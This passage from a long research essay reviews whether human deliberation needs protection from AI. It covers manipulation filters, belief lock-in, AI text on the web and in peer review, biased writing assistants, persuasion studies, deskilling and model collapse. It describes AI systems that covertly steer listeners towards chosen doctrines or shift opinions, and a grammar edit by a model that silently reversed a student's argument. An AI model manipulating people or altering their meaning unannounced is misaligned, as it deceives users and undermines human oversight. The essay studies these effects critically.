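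Christiano argues for such filters by distinguishing the conclusion a person would reach under ideal deliberation, the conclusion they actually reach, and their AI's best estimate of the ideal conclusion after seeing the actual one. An attacker sends a message to distort the person's actual conclusion, hoping to shift the AI's estimate as well. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, it can also predict the distortion, and it will treat the actual conclusion as weaker evidence about the ideal one. The attacker then can't send a message that would push the AI's estimate in a direction chosen beforehand.

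The condition is hard to meet, and Dai gives an example of where it may fail. An attacker's AI holds what looks like an ordinary conversation about ethics, but from several replies that a sincere person might write, it always chooses the one that moves the listener towards a particular doctrine. Christiano answers that the defending AI would detect that the replies kept pushing the same way, but accepts that it may be unable to tell steering from honest argument if the right conclusion depends on things that only other people know. Dai also worries about a filter that blocks whatever an uncompromised person would be unlikely to say. Someone who had honestly changed their mind would look like a victim of manipulation, so moral progress would depend on which changes of mind the filter could predict.

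### How feedback could fix views in place

AI can also narrow people's views when nobody is trying to persuade them. A model learns from what people write, people adopt some of what it tells them, and the next model learns from the result. Suppose the people of a town are on average 60% sure of some claim, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A model trained on their writing repeats their view, and each of them treats it as independent evidence of the same strength. The odds become 2.25 to 1, or 69%. If the developer retrains the model and the town consults it again, confidence rises to 84%, and after a third round to 96%. The townspeople have become more confident without any new evidence, by counting their own opinion several times.

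Tianyi Qiu and colleagues set out this idea in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025). In their formal model, people and an AI learn from each other's beliefs, and the group can become fixed on a false belief if the trust between them is strong enough. They also simulated this mutual learning with language models and examined records of real conversations with GPT models, in which the variety of ideas fell suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower.

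The conversation data are consistent with the hypothesis but don't establish it. A new version may attract different users or be used for different tasks, and either could make conversations less varied without changing anyone's beliefs. What people type into a chatbot is also a limited guide to what they value. The formal model shows that lock-in is possible under its assumptions, but how much people actually trust these systems and how much new evidence they get from other sources are empirical questions.

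Of the arguments here, this feedback loop is the best reason to exclude even a well-meaning AI from some discussions, because an honest model can still repeat a town's own views back to it. But the loop depends on people mistaking those repeated views for independent evidence, so a group could also weaken it by consulting sources that didn't learn from the group, or by asking the model where its answer came from. If a developer trains a model on what an AI-free group writes, that group's views enter the loop too.

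### The long reflection

Some philosophers have proposed that humanity as a whole should take time to settle its values. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) calls this the long reflection. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Ord's three-phase strategy. Humanity first reaches existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", then undertakes the long reflection, and only after that sets about achieving its potential.

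The philosopher William MacAskill discussed the idea in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. According to the interview notes, people today are probably making serious moral errors, as earlier generations did, and common-sense intuitions may preserve them. If humanity is going to spread to the stars, it could be worth spending hundreds or thousands of years on moral reflection first, to avoid carrying those errors with it.

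One objection is that more time doesn't guarantee better values. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to MacAskill that if moral progress is a random walk and we have been lucky so far, a thousand years of reflection might lose the gains. MacAskill replied that moral progress isn't generally random, because the quality of arguments influences what people believe, though it is "a weak force, unfortunately". Ord similarly writes that truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread, and that it matters more where people encourage rigorous debate. Both therefore think the outcome depends on the conditions of the debate, and Dai's doubts are also about those conditions.

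Neither Ord's three phases nor MacAskill's answer requires people to reflect without AI. An aligned AI might even get through the arguments in an afternoon. Christiano gives one reason people might still want to take centuries. The kind of moral change they know and trust has come from many people talking, gradually refining their norms and raising new generations. Being able to speed this up doesn't oblige anyone to do so before they understand what the faster process would do to them. This is an argument for letting people set the pace, which they could do with some AI help.

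### Can an AI be a partner in deliberation?

Democratic theorists raise a different concern, which would remain even if AI never manipulated anyone. In *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Lowry Pressly asks what citizens may lose or gain when machines become their partners in democratic deliberation. One reason to expect a loss is the view, long defended by the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, that citizens owe one another reasons for the laws that bind them all. On that view, having something useful to contribute isn't enough to make someone a party to the discussion.

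In the hospital case, Ana and the retired nurse may both end up as patients on the ward at three in the morning. If the nurse loses the vote, she has some reason to accept the result, because people who face the same risk listened to her objections and answered them. A chatbot could give the same answers, perhaps better ones, but it will never be a patient, so it doesn't share that risk with her, and she doesn't owe it an explanation for her vote.

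A commentary in Communications of the ACM accepts that AI mediators can support deliberation, but argues that they should not replace the "messy and seemingly inefficient" work by which people build relationships. A group that reaches a good compromise because software handled all its disagreements may be no better at handling its next disagreement.

The first of two replies comes from Low, Duys and colleagues (2026). *Habermolt* argues that even with an AI mediator, taking part requires more time and attention than most people can spare, and it describes AI agents that deliberate on behalf of their users. A night-shift worker who can't attend the patients' group might prefer an agent that speaks for them to having no voice at all. But the worker wouldn't hear the other patients' reasons. The debates that Jang and colleagues simulated also ended with the opposite majority from the human panel's,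 which suggests that an agent may not change its mind as its user would.

The second reply, which seems stronger, is that people can exclude AI as a member of the discussion and still use it as a tool. The retired nurse's translation program lets another citizen take part without becoming a participant itself. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate* argues that the same tool can strengthen a skill in one setting and replace it in another. Participants may also like the results. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that they endorsed an AI system's statements of common ground more than those of human mediators. The democratic argument therefore gives good grounds for reserving membership and the work of listening for people, but much weaker grounds for banning every tool.

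### All AI, or only untrusted AI?

By itself, the danger of manipulation justifies excluding only AI that might manipulate people. If people could identify a trustworthy model, excluding it would deprive them of a useful critic, and possibly of their best defence against untrustworthy models. Barnes hopes for such a world, in which independent groups set standards of truthfulness and most people use filters that admit only certified humans and certified-truthful AI. But the timing matters, because once persuasive systems are widespread, whoever controls them may be able to take over the certification too.

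Certification is also harder for values than for facts. A tester can check a model's claims about drug doses against a pharmacy reference, but has no similar reference for judging whether the model leads patients to worry too much or too little about a risk. Dai's point about metaphilosophy applies here, since there is no agreed test for whether a philosophical argument is correct. A model that passes every factual test might still steer people's values, and they might trust it more because it passed.

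People can't prove that they reason well about morality either, and they often manipulate one another. AI differs mainly in scale. A charismatic member can mislead one patients' group, but a widely used model could push every group in the country the same way, and comparing the groups would then not reveal its influence. Keeping some groups free of AI would preserve a basis for comparison, even if their members reasoned no better than anyone else.

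Excluding AI also gives incomplete protection. A member can bring an argument that an AI made more persuasive, and a group without AI may be worse at spotting it than a group with a good AI filter. So the case for excluding all AI is strongest for discussions of values, as a temporary precaution while nobody can reliably tell which systems deserve trust. People also have to decide at some point whether to trust a particular model, and it would be unwise to let that model guide the decision.

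### Slow deliberation and fast decisions

A group that deliberates without AI may reach a wise conclusion only after the matter has been decided. Christiano illustrates this problem with the example of Alice and Bob. Early on, neither knows who will end up more powerful, so both would gladly promise to treat the other with respect. If they talk at a comfortable pace while their AI systems compete at full speed, one of them may be far ahead before they agree on anything, and would no longer have the same reason to make that promise. Christiano suggests a quick, minimal agreement, such as a promise to avoid learning who has won until they have negotiated a better agreement, but describes such ideas as "pretty weird".

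Christiano had pictured people deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but conceded under questioning that this might be unrealistic. His best guess was that some people would take years or decades over their decisions, and that quickly reached agreements would keep them from losing out by being slow. In that case, fast systems, or people relying on them, would set the terms for slow deliberation. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, now thinks that some AI risks other than takeover probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause, such as one of several decades.

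Waiting might reduce the future's total value only slightly. Galaxies move out of reach every year, but Ord describes the relative loss as rather slow, and Christiano guesses that a year's delay loses about a billionth of that value. Those estimates leave out the people who would die this year of something that faster progress might have cured. Their families could reasonably object to a thousand years of reflection.

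Slow deliberation can still govern fast decisions if people use it to set limits on them. The patients' group can't review thousands of answers a night, but it can decide once how many dosing errors would make the hospital switch the service off, and revisit the figure a year later. This works only while the hospital can still switch the service off. If the managers dismiss the night nurses and sign a ten-year contract before the group first meets, the group can change very little, however carefully its members deliberate.

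## How far has AI already changed what people write, say and think?

The case for an enclave is stronger if AI is already changing the people and writing outside it. Changes in text are the easiest to measure, because researchers can compare archived web pages with new ones. They can do something similar for speech using recordings. No such archive exists for opinions and skills, so researchers have to test people directly.

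### How much of the web AI has written

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 web snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran all 490,000 pages through an AI detector, a program that estimates from a text alone whether AI wrote or heavily edited it. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI.

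That sample includes many pages older than ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Among pages dated after its release, 35% showed signs of AI. But the Pew Research Center, which ran the study, says only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. Undated pages may be different. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, when there was little AI text to find.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found the same figure with a different method. The study took monthly samples of newly published websites from the Internet Archive and estimated that by mid-2025 about 35% contained AI-generated or AI-assisted text. The two estimates support each other less than they seem to, because both teams used detectors from the same company, Pangram, and any flaw the detectors share would affect both results.

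A third estimate is much higher. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 24% of all web pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. For English pages the figure was 32.8%, about three times Pew's. They analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages from the archive that Pew used, with the same Pangram model and, for English, a second detector of a different kind. They used pages from before 2022 to measure how often the detectors flag human writing, and texts known to come from AI to measure how often they miss AI writing, then corrected their estimates for both errors.

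Missed AI text explains only a little of this gap. On one benchmark, the detector both teams used caught 72% of fully AI-written English texts. If it did equally well on Pew's pages and wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written ones, the true share *x* would satisfy 0.72*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*) = 0.10, making *x* about 13%. The teams also set the detector's threshold differently, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. It isn't clear whether those choices explain the rest of the gap. By the summer of 2026, AI had probably written or helped write between a tenth and a third of English-language pages, and the share is rising faster than before. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since.

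Page counts are also a poor measure of what people read, because each page counts once, however many people visit it. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many well-connected sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, which includes a dog-walking service and a roofing contractor, but on 11.6% in the most connected group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union. On American government and university domains it was about 6%. But the archive leaves out most large social media platforms, and the 500-character minimum excludes most standalone comments. None of these figures applies to short forum posts like Ana's, where much public argument takes place.

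Dolezal and colleagues also looked for six harms that people expect from AI text, checking whether a monthly measure of each one moved with the share of AI text. As AI text spread, websites became more alike in meaning and more positive in tone. AI-written sites were 33% more similar to one another than other sites were, and their average positivity score was about double. The researchers found no significant link with the other four harms, which were factual errors, missing links to sources, padding and a uniform style. In their survey of US adults, however, 75% thought AI was making factual errors more common online, and 83% thought individual styles were disappearing.

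The survey respondents may still be right about errors. Fifty people each fact-checked five articles, which comes to fewer than eight articles for each month of the study. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate rise in errors. Similarity scores could also rise without any viewpoint disappearing. Two pages can score as similar because they cover the same subject, so many new AI-written marketing pages would raise the average.

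### AI's favourite words in speech

To test whether ChatGPT has changed how people speak as well as what they write, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, transcribed 360,445 academic talks from YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes. To identify the words ChatGPT favours, they first had several GPT models polish or rephrase human-written texts and compared the word counts before and after. "Delve" ranked first, and the list also included "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous".

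Word use changes over time even without AI, so simply comparing counts from before and after ChatGPT's release would prove little. The researchers therefore built a synthetic control. They took roughly 100 words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do, and found the weighted combination whose use most closely matched that of "delve" over the four years before the release. The use of that combination over the next 18 months gives an estimate of how often people would have used "delve" without ChatGPT.

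In the academic talks, the use of "delve" rose well above its control. To check that this wasn't chance, the researchers repeated the procedure on ordinary words, treating each as if ChatGPT favoured it, and hardly any showed so large a gap (*p* = 0.010). The gap was also widest when they dated the change from ChatGPT's release instead of an earlier date. Use of many of the 20 words that ChatGPT most favours grew by 25% to 50% a year. Use of others didn't change significantly, and none significantly declined.

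Some academics read from scripts, which they may have written with ChatGPT. The podcasts are a better test, because the researchers kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking. "Delve" became significantly more common in podcasts about science and technology, business and education, but not in those about religion or sport. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar pattern in 22.1 million words of unscripted science and technology podcasts. Words associated with AI became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no consistent change. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether exposure to AI or ordinary language change explains the increase.

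Yakura and colleagues suggest that the words may already be reaching people who have never used ChatGPT. This is plausible, since people learn words from each other, but transcripts don't show which speakers had used ChatGPT.

A change of vocabulary also doesn't show a change of belief. If Ana says that the hospital should "delve into" the risks when she would once have said "look into", her opinion of the plan is the same. People pick up words even from colleagues they disagree with. An AI could also talk her out of her objection without changing her vocabulary. The recordings show that some of AI's verbal habits probably get into unaided conversation, but we can't tell from word counts whether its opinions and mistakes do too.

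### When help with writing changes the argument

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chatbot to use however they liked. Twelve of the 55 refused to have it write any of the essay, and another 16 used it only lightly, for instance to look things up or criticise a draft. The remaining 27 had it produce much of their text.

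The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy AI users than among people who wrote without AI, according to a separate AI model that classified the essays. Heavy users also felt that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice. Yet they were about as satisfied as the people who wrote without AI, so a developer who measured only satisfaction would see no problem.

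The trial randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but the heavy users chose to rely on it, so comparing them with people without AI isn't a randomised comparison. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness may be more willing to let the chatbot write the essay, and a neutral essay would then report that person's opinion correctly. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but would probably show a smaller difference, since about half of the 55 barely used the chatbot to write.

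When the researchers mapped the essays by meaning, the light users' essays looked much like those written without AI. But the light users' essays cited expert opinion, which the unaided ones rarely did, so some of the argument probably came from the chatbot even though the wording didn't.

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues removed the writer's choice. They used essays on self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had received comments from an expert and revised the essay by hand. To compare the AI revisions with the students' own, the researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to three AI models and asked for five kinds of revision, from a thorough rewrite to a grammar correction.

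All three models changed the essays more than the students did, and pushed them in the same direction, while the students' own changes took their essays in different directions. Even when the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, mostly replacing personal experience with impersonal argument. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model that was supposed to correct the grammar changed this reason to the reverse, that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, but added that this was true only until the country could introduce the cars efficiently.

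The experiment gave writers no chance to reject bad edits, which they can do in practice. It also used small, cheap models, and newer ones may follow instructions more closely. But a writer has to notice a change of meaning before rejecting it, and people often ask for a grammar check so that they don't have to reread every sentence. AI edits can also mislead readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) defines distortion as a systematic change, caused by AI help, in how readers perceive the writer and the writer's opinions. If the chatbot turned Ana's objection to the night-time service into a balanced list of benefits and drawbacks, the hospital could reasonably record her as undecided.

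### Peer reviews at an AI conference

Students writing for a study may not care much about the result. Scientific peer review is a better test of whether professionals keep their own judgment when they use AI. It is also a form of checking, since reviewers decide which research other scientists should trust.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences in AI research, publishes its reviews. ICLR reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for the 2026 conference. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a detector on the reviews, which marked 15,899 as entirely AI-written and found some AI involvement in more than half. Emi works for the company that sells the detector, but also ran it on the conference's 2022 reviews as a check, and it marked none as entirely AI-written.

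Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that had each received one fully human review and one fully AI-generated one, which holds the quality of the paper constant. They write in their summary that the AI reviews scored papers a full point higher, but the averages they report are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.3. A typical paper has about four reviews, so replacing one human review with an AI one would raise its average by less than a tenth of a point. That could change the decision on a borderline paper, but not most decisions.

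Human and AI reviews differed more in their reasons than in their scores. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. AI reviews were more than twice as likely to mention reproducibility, and 84% more likely to mention whether a method would work at larger scale. Reproducibility matters, and authors may welcome comments on it. But if a fifth of reviewers apply one model's criteria for good research, authors will learn to write to those criteria, even though no committee has discussed whether the field wants them.

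Emi argues from the scores that AI did some of the judging as well as the writing. If reviewers had formed their own opinions and used AI only to phrase them, AI-written and human-written reviews should have the same average score. The argument is suggestive, but reviewers who let AI write their reviews may be those who would have read the paper quickly and scored it generously even without AI. Comparing reviews of the same paper doesn't remove this difference between reviewers.

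*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found that AI-aided peer reviews were kinder to weak papers. It studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three AI conferences, using vocabulary to estimate how much of each text came from AI. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, AI-aided reviewers scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-aided papers 0.63 points higher. After accounting for paper quality, the researchers attributed the larger gap for AI-aided papers to weak papers being more often AI-aided, rather than to a preference for AI-aided writing.

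Sharma and colleagues also had AI models write complete reviews. The scores were so close together that they hardly separated good papers from bad. Human reviewers who used AI were much less lenient than the models alone, so they were evidently still exercising some judgment. Bunched scores are a bigger problem for anyone who depends on reviews than a slightly high average, because an editor can subtract 0.3 from every AI review but can't recover a distinction that the reviewer never made.

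ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI as long as they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, although Abdulhai and colleagues describe AI use in these reviews as forbidden. Heavy AI use also appears in position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, received 969 of them for its 2026 position paper track. In 28.2% of these, Pangram's detector found AI-generated text in every section it examined. Anyone collecting these papers as a record of what researchers think therefore can't assume the arguments began with the researchers, although AI may not have written every word and the researchers may still hold the views they submitted.

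### Do people's own opinions move?

People can submit an AI-written argument without believing it, so researchers have used deliberately biased writing assistants to test whether opinions change along with the text. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's side, as did their answers to an attitude survey afterwards.

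Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the same idea on more serious subjects in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They ran two experiments with a total of 2,582 people, and published their plans in advance. As participants typed, an AI assistant suggested biased ways to continue. The subjects included the death penalty, standardised tests in education, and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Afterwards, participants' stated attitudes had moved towards the position the suggestions favoured. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

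The failure of the warnings suggests that telling members to be careful may not be enough for a group that allows AI. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points to a likely reason: people shift from generating ideas to evaluating the ones they are offered, as other studies of writing aids have also found. A warning may make people judge suggestions more strictly, but it doesn't bring back the ideas they would have had without the suggestions.

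These experiments show that biased suggestions can change opinions, but they don't measure how much ordinary assistants have already changed them. The researchers chose the bias, and they surveyed people soon after the writing task, so the shift may have faded within days. Williams-Ceci points out in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people already encounter such suggestions in email, documents and social media. Small shifts from many messages might add up to a large change in someone's opinions, or each might fade before the next. No study described here followed people long enough to tell which happens.

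*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which almost 77,000 people in the UK each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a much smaller effect. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. However, the participants had agreed to discuss politics with an AI, which few voters do at a campaign's request.

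More often, people ask a chatbot their own questions. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 21% of US adults said they had used, or planned to use, AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. The effect on them may be similar to that of a web search. Researchers in the UK ran randomised trials with 2,858 people for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). Asking a chatbot about political issues increased people's belief in true statements and reduced their belief in false ones about as much as searching the web themselves did.

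The two sets of results are compatible. A model built to persuade can change people's views and mislead them, while a general-purpose model that answers questions can inform them about as well as a search engine. But the trials compared only how much people knew, so they don't show whether chatbot users' mistakes were more alike than those of people who searched for themselves.

A change of opinion isn't harmful in itself, since deliberative polls change opinions too, but it is a problem for oversight when people take on the AI's errors. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a 2024 experiment, comes closer to measuring that. Participants judged whether arrays of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI with a known bias and could change their own. They switched on about a third of trials when the AI disagreed with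 them, and almost never when it agreed. As a group, they had shown almost no bias after their first few practice rounds, but working with the biased AI made them more biased. Judging faces is very different from judging a hospital's safety plan, but because the researchers knew which way the AI was wrong, they could see people's judgements shift in the same direction.

### Unaided skill

The best-known measurement of the skill loss that Mitchell and colleagues warn about comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four clinics in Poland had introduced AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen, but doctors there still did some examinations without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared those unaided examinations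 from before and after the AI arrived. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

If lost skill caused the whole drop, about one patient in 17 left without a diagnosis that the same doctors would have made a few months earlier. But the study compared two periods and had no comparison group of clinics that went without AI over the same months. The later patients may have been healthier, or the doctors busier. The clinics may also have kept AI for the patients who seemed most likely to have adenomas, which would lower the unaided rate without anyone losing skill. The drop is large enough to take seriously, and a trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for several months could show how much of it comes from lost skill.

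The doctors did worse when no AI was present, which matters for oversight because it means that hiding the AI's answer would not have helped. Regular unaided practice might help, but it may be harder to maintain skills that nobody scores. A clinic can count the adenomas its doctors find, but a patients' group has no similar measure of how well its members find objections to a plan.

### How the evidence bears on the five grades

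Most of the large numbers above concern text that AI wrote or edited, the two most visible grades of influence. The web studies count these together, so their headline figures don't distinguish pages a chatbot wrote from pages it only edited. The difference may be smaller than writers think. The "grammar" edit that reversed a student's argument was level 4 on the REAL disclosure scale because it changed the meaning, but the student would have reported it in good faith as level 1. An enclave that allowed light edits would therefore need its members to compare the edited version with their own draft, or to use a spelling checker that can't rewrite sentences.

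The evidence on how AI-supplied facts and arguments affect people is mostly experimental, and it is mixed. Suggestions that appear while someone is writing can bias their opinions. Looking things up with a chatbot may leave people better informed, and their essays may look like those of people who didn't use one. This complicates enforcement because a group that examined only its members' texts would catch the heavy users in the essay trial but miss the light users, whose arguments may also have come partly from the chatbot.

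The evidence is weakest on the lasting effects of earlier AI use. The opinion experiments mostly tested people soon after they used the AI, while Ana talked to a chatbot a month before she wrote her post. The colonoscopy study covers a longer period, but it measured a practised skill and had no comparison group. The podcast studies are the best sign that simply living among AI text changes people, but they measured only the words people used. A rule that bans AI during human-only deliberation but allows members to have used it beforehand therefore rests partly on a guess that their earlier exposure doesn't matter much.

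None of these studies measured whether people who use AI have come to make the same mistakes as it does when they judge without it, which is the most important question for checking AI. Researchers could test this by finding questions that a popular model gets wrong and asking people to answer them without AI, comparing those who have used the model for months with those who have not. It would be better to assign people to these groups at random than to compare people who chose for themselves, though some regular users would have to be persuaded to stop.

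Researchers also need people or texts to compare with. Several of the teams above used web pages, student essays and conference reviews from before ChatGPT as their standard of human writing. That material can't show what unaided people would write about a newer subject, such as the hospital's night-time service, so a comparison on a new subject needs people who are working without AI now.

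## Does AI training still need text and ratings from unaided people?

Researchers need unaided people for comparison, but AI developers may have a more basic need for them, to keep new models from getting worse. As AI writes more of the web, developers who train on web text train partly on the output of older models, which risks model collapse. How much harm this does depends on what else is in the training data, and the answer differs for text and ratings.

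### How copies of copies lose variety

Suppose a program has to learn the distribution of adult heights in a town, which is normal (a bell curve). It calculates the average and variance (the average squared distance from that average) of *n* people's heights, then generates *n* new heights from a bell curve with that average and variance. A second program learns only from those generated heights, a third only from the heights the second generates, and so on.

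Each round loses a little variance, because a sample's values lie closer to their own average than to the true one. The expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/*n* each time, so (1 − 1/*n*)^*k* of it remains after *k* rounds. With *n* = 100, one round removes only 1% of the variance, but after 100 rounds about 37% is left. By then the programs rarely generate a very tall or very short person.

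Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when they calculate the variance. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the correction doesn't prevent collapse. With the correction, the average variance over many runs stays constant, but only because a few runs have very large variance. In any single run the variance still shrinks towards zero.

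Suresh and colleagues also calculate how quickly a simple model of word frequencies loses words. By their formula, a word that occurs 100 times in a large original text is almost certain to survive ten rounds of copying. A word that occurs ten times has about an 82% chance, and a word that occurs once has about a 16% chance. Common words survive for a very long time, so a developer who looked only at typical output might not notice that rare words were disappearing.

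### The warning and the reply

The best-known warning came from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on a dataset of the same size generated by the one before it. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly. They concluded that developers must preserve original human data and keep collecting new data that AI did not write.

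In the version without original text, each dataset replaced the one before. But older web text usually remains available after a model is trained, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with adding to it. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. Error rose with every round when each model's stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. They also proved that, for a simple kind of model, adding data keeps error below a fixed limit however many rounds follow.

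The same change keeps the heights varied. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove a bound that covers this case in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. If every program learns from the original 100 heights together with all the invented ones, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value, however many invented heights are added.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' language experiment is weaker evidence about human writing than it looks, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories. It shows that models can match another model's simple prose, which has few unusual features to lose. In a separate experiment with photographs of faces, adding to the data slowed the rise in error and preserved large differences such as gender, but the later models seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories.

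### What counts as collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit, and the disappearance of rare data. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered collapse avoided because the error had stopped rising.

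Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic failure as long as real and synthetic data accumulate together. They expect models to lose some rare data, though they can't say how much or how quickly. Schaeffer also co-wrote the 2024 reply, so this isn't a neutral verdict, but by predicting some loss of rare data, they concede an important part of the original warning.

Other researchers remain more worried. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) still describes collapse as generally irreversible, though it lists keeping real data among the remedies. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), developers need more human data to prevent collapse than earlier work implied.

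Turgeman and Tirer's paper, from November 2026, studies a setting closer to how developers collect web text. Each new batch mixes real and synthetic samples, unlabelled. The program still arrives at the true distribution if any fixed share of each batch is real, even 1%, or if that share shrinks towards zero slowly enough.

However, the estimate may become accurate too slowly to be much use to a developer. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimate of the average improves about as fast as it would with real data alone, but above half it improves much more slowly. With batches of equal size, halving the squared error takes about twice as much data when less than half of each batch is synthetic, and about 32 times as much when 90% is. The estimates of AI text on the English-language web are still below half, so in this idealised setting developers would lose little by leaving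 it in.

Language is far more complicated than a bell curve, and these proofs also assume that what the model is trying to learn doesn't change. If people's writing is becoming more like AI's, a model could learn present-day human writing perfectly and still miss something people used to write.

### How much synthetic text developers already use

Developers now deliberately generate trillions of tokens of synthetic text for training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of open models. Four of them share a training collection of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of which are synthetic. For the models in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), a data company generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. It made about 6.5 trillion of these by having models rephrase web documents, for instance by turning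 an article into questions and answers.

Rephrasing works well because the content still comes from the source document. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of data. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. Models trained only on textbook-style passages, which another model had composed from keywords, did notably worse, and some mixtures containing these passages showed patterns predicted by the theory of model collapse. The study covered only one generation of copying, so it doesn't show the effects of repeated copying.

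Rephrasing also makes scarce human text more useful for training. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), rephrasing a limited collection made it 3.4 to 5.2 times as useful as repeating it did, with no sign of collapse.

The French company Pleias has gone furthest towards doing without human text. For *It's All Training* (2026), its researchers and their partners trained models entirely on synthetic text. The models came within 0.7 points of Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size, on open-ended tasks, with far less training data. But the researchers had generated the synthetic text from 58,698 human-written Wikipedia articles, using models that had learned from human text. The models trained on it lagged on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, which the researchers attribute to the limited set of sources.

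### When people select and improve AI text

The writer Gwern argues in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* that where a text came from matters less than what a person has done to it. Gwern's proposed rule for the forum LessWrong would accept AI text if the poster had improved it enough to make it worth reading and training on. The poster would have to check that the references exist and support the claims, fix mistakes, and confirm that any AI edits improve the text. Gwern would treat unimproved AI text as spam and ban people for posting it, but would not ban AI use.

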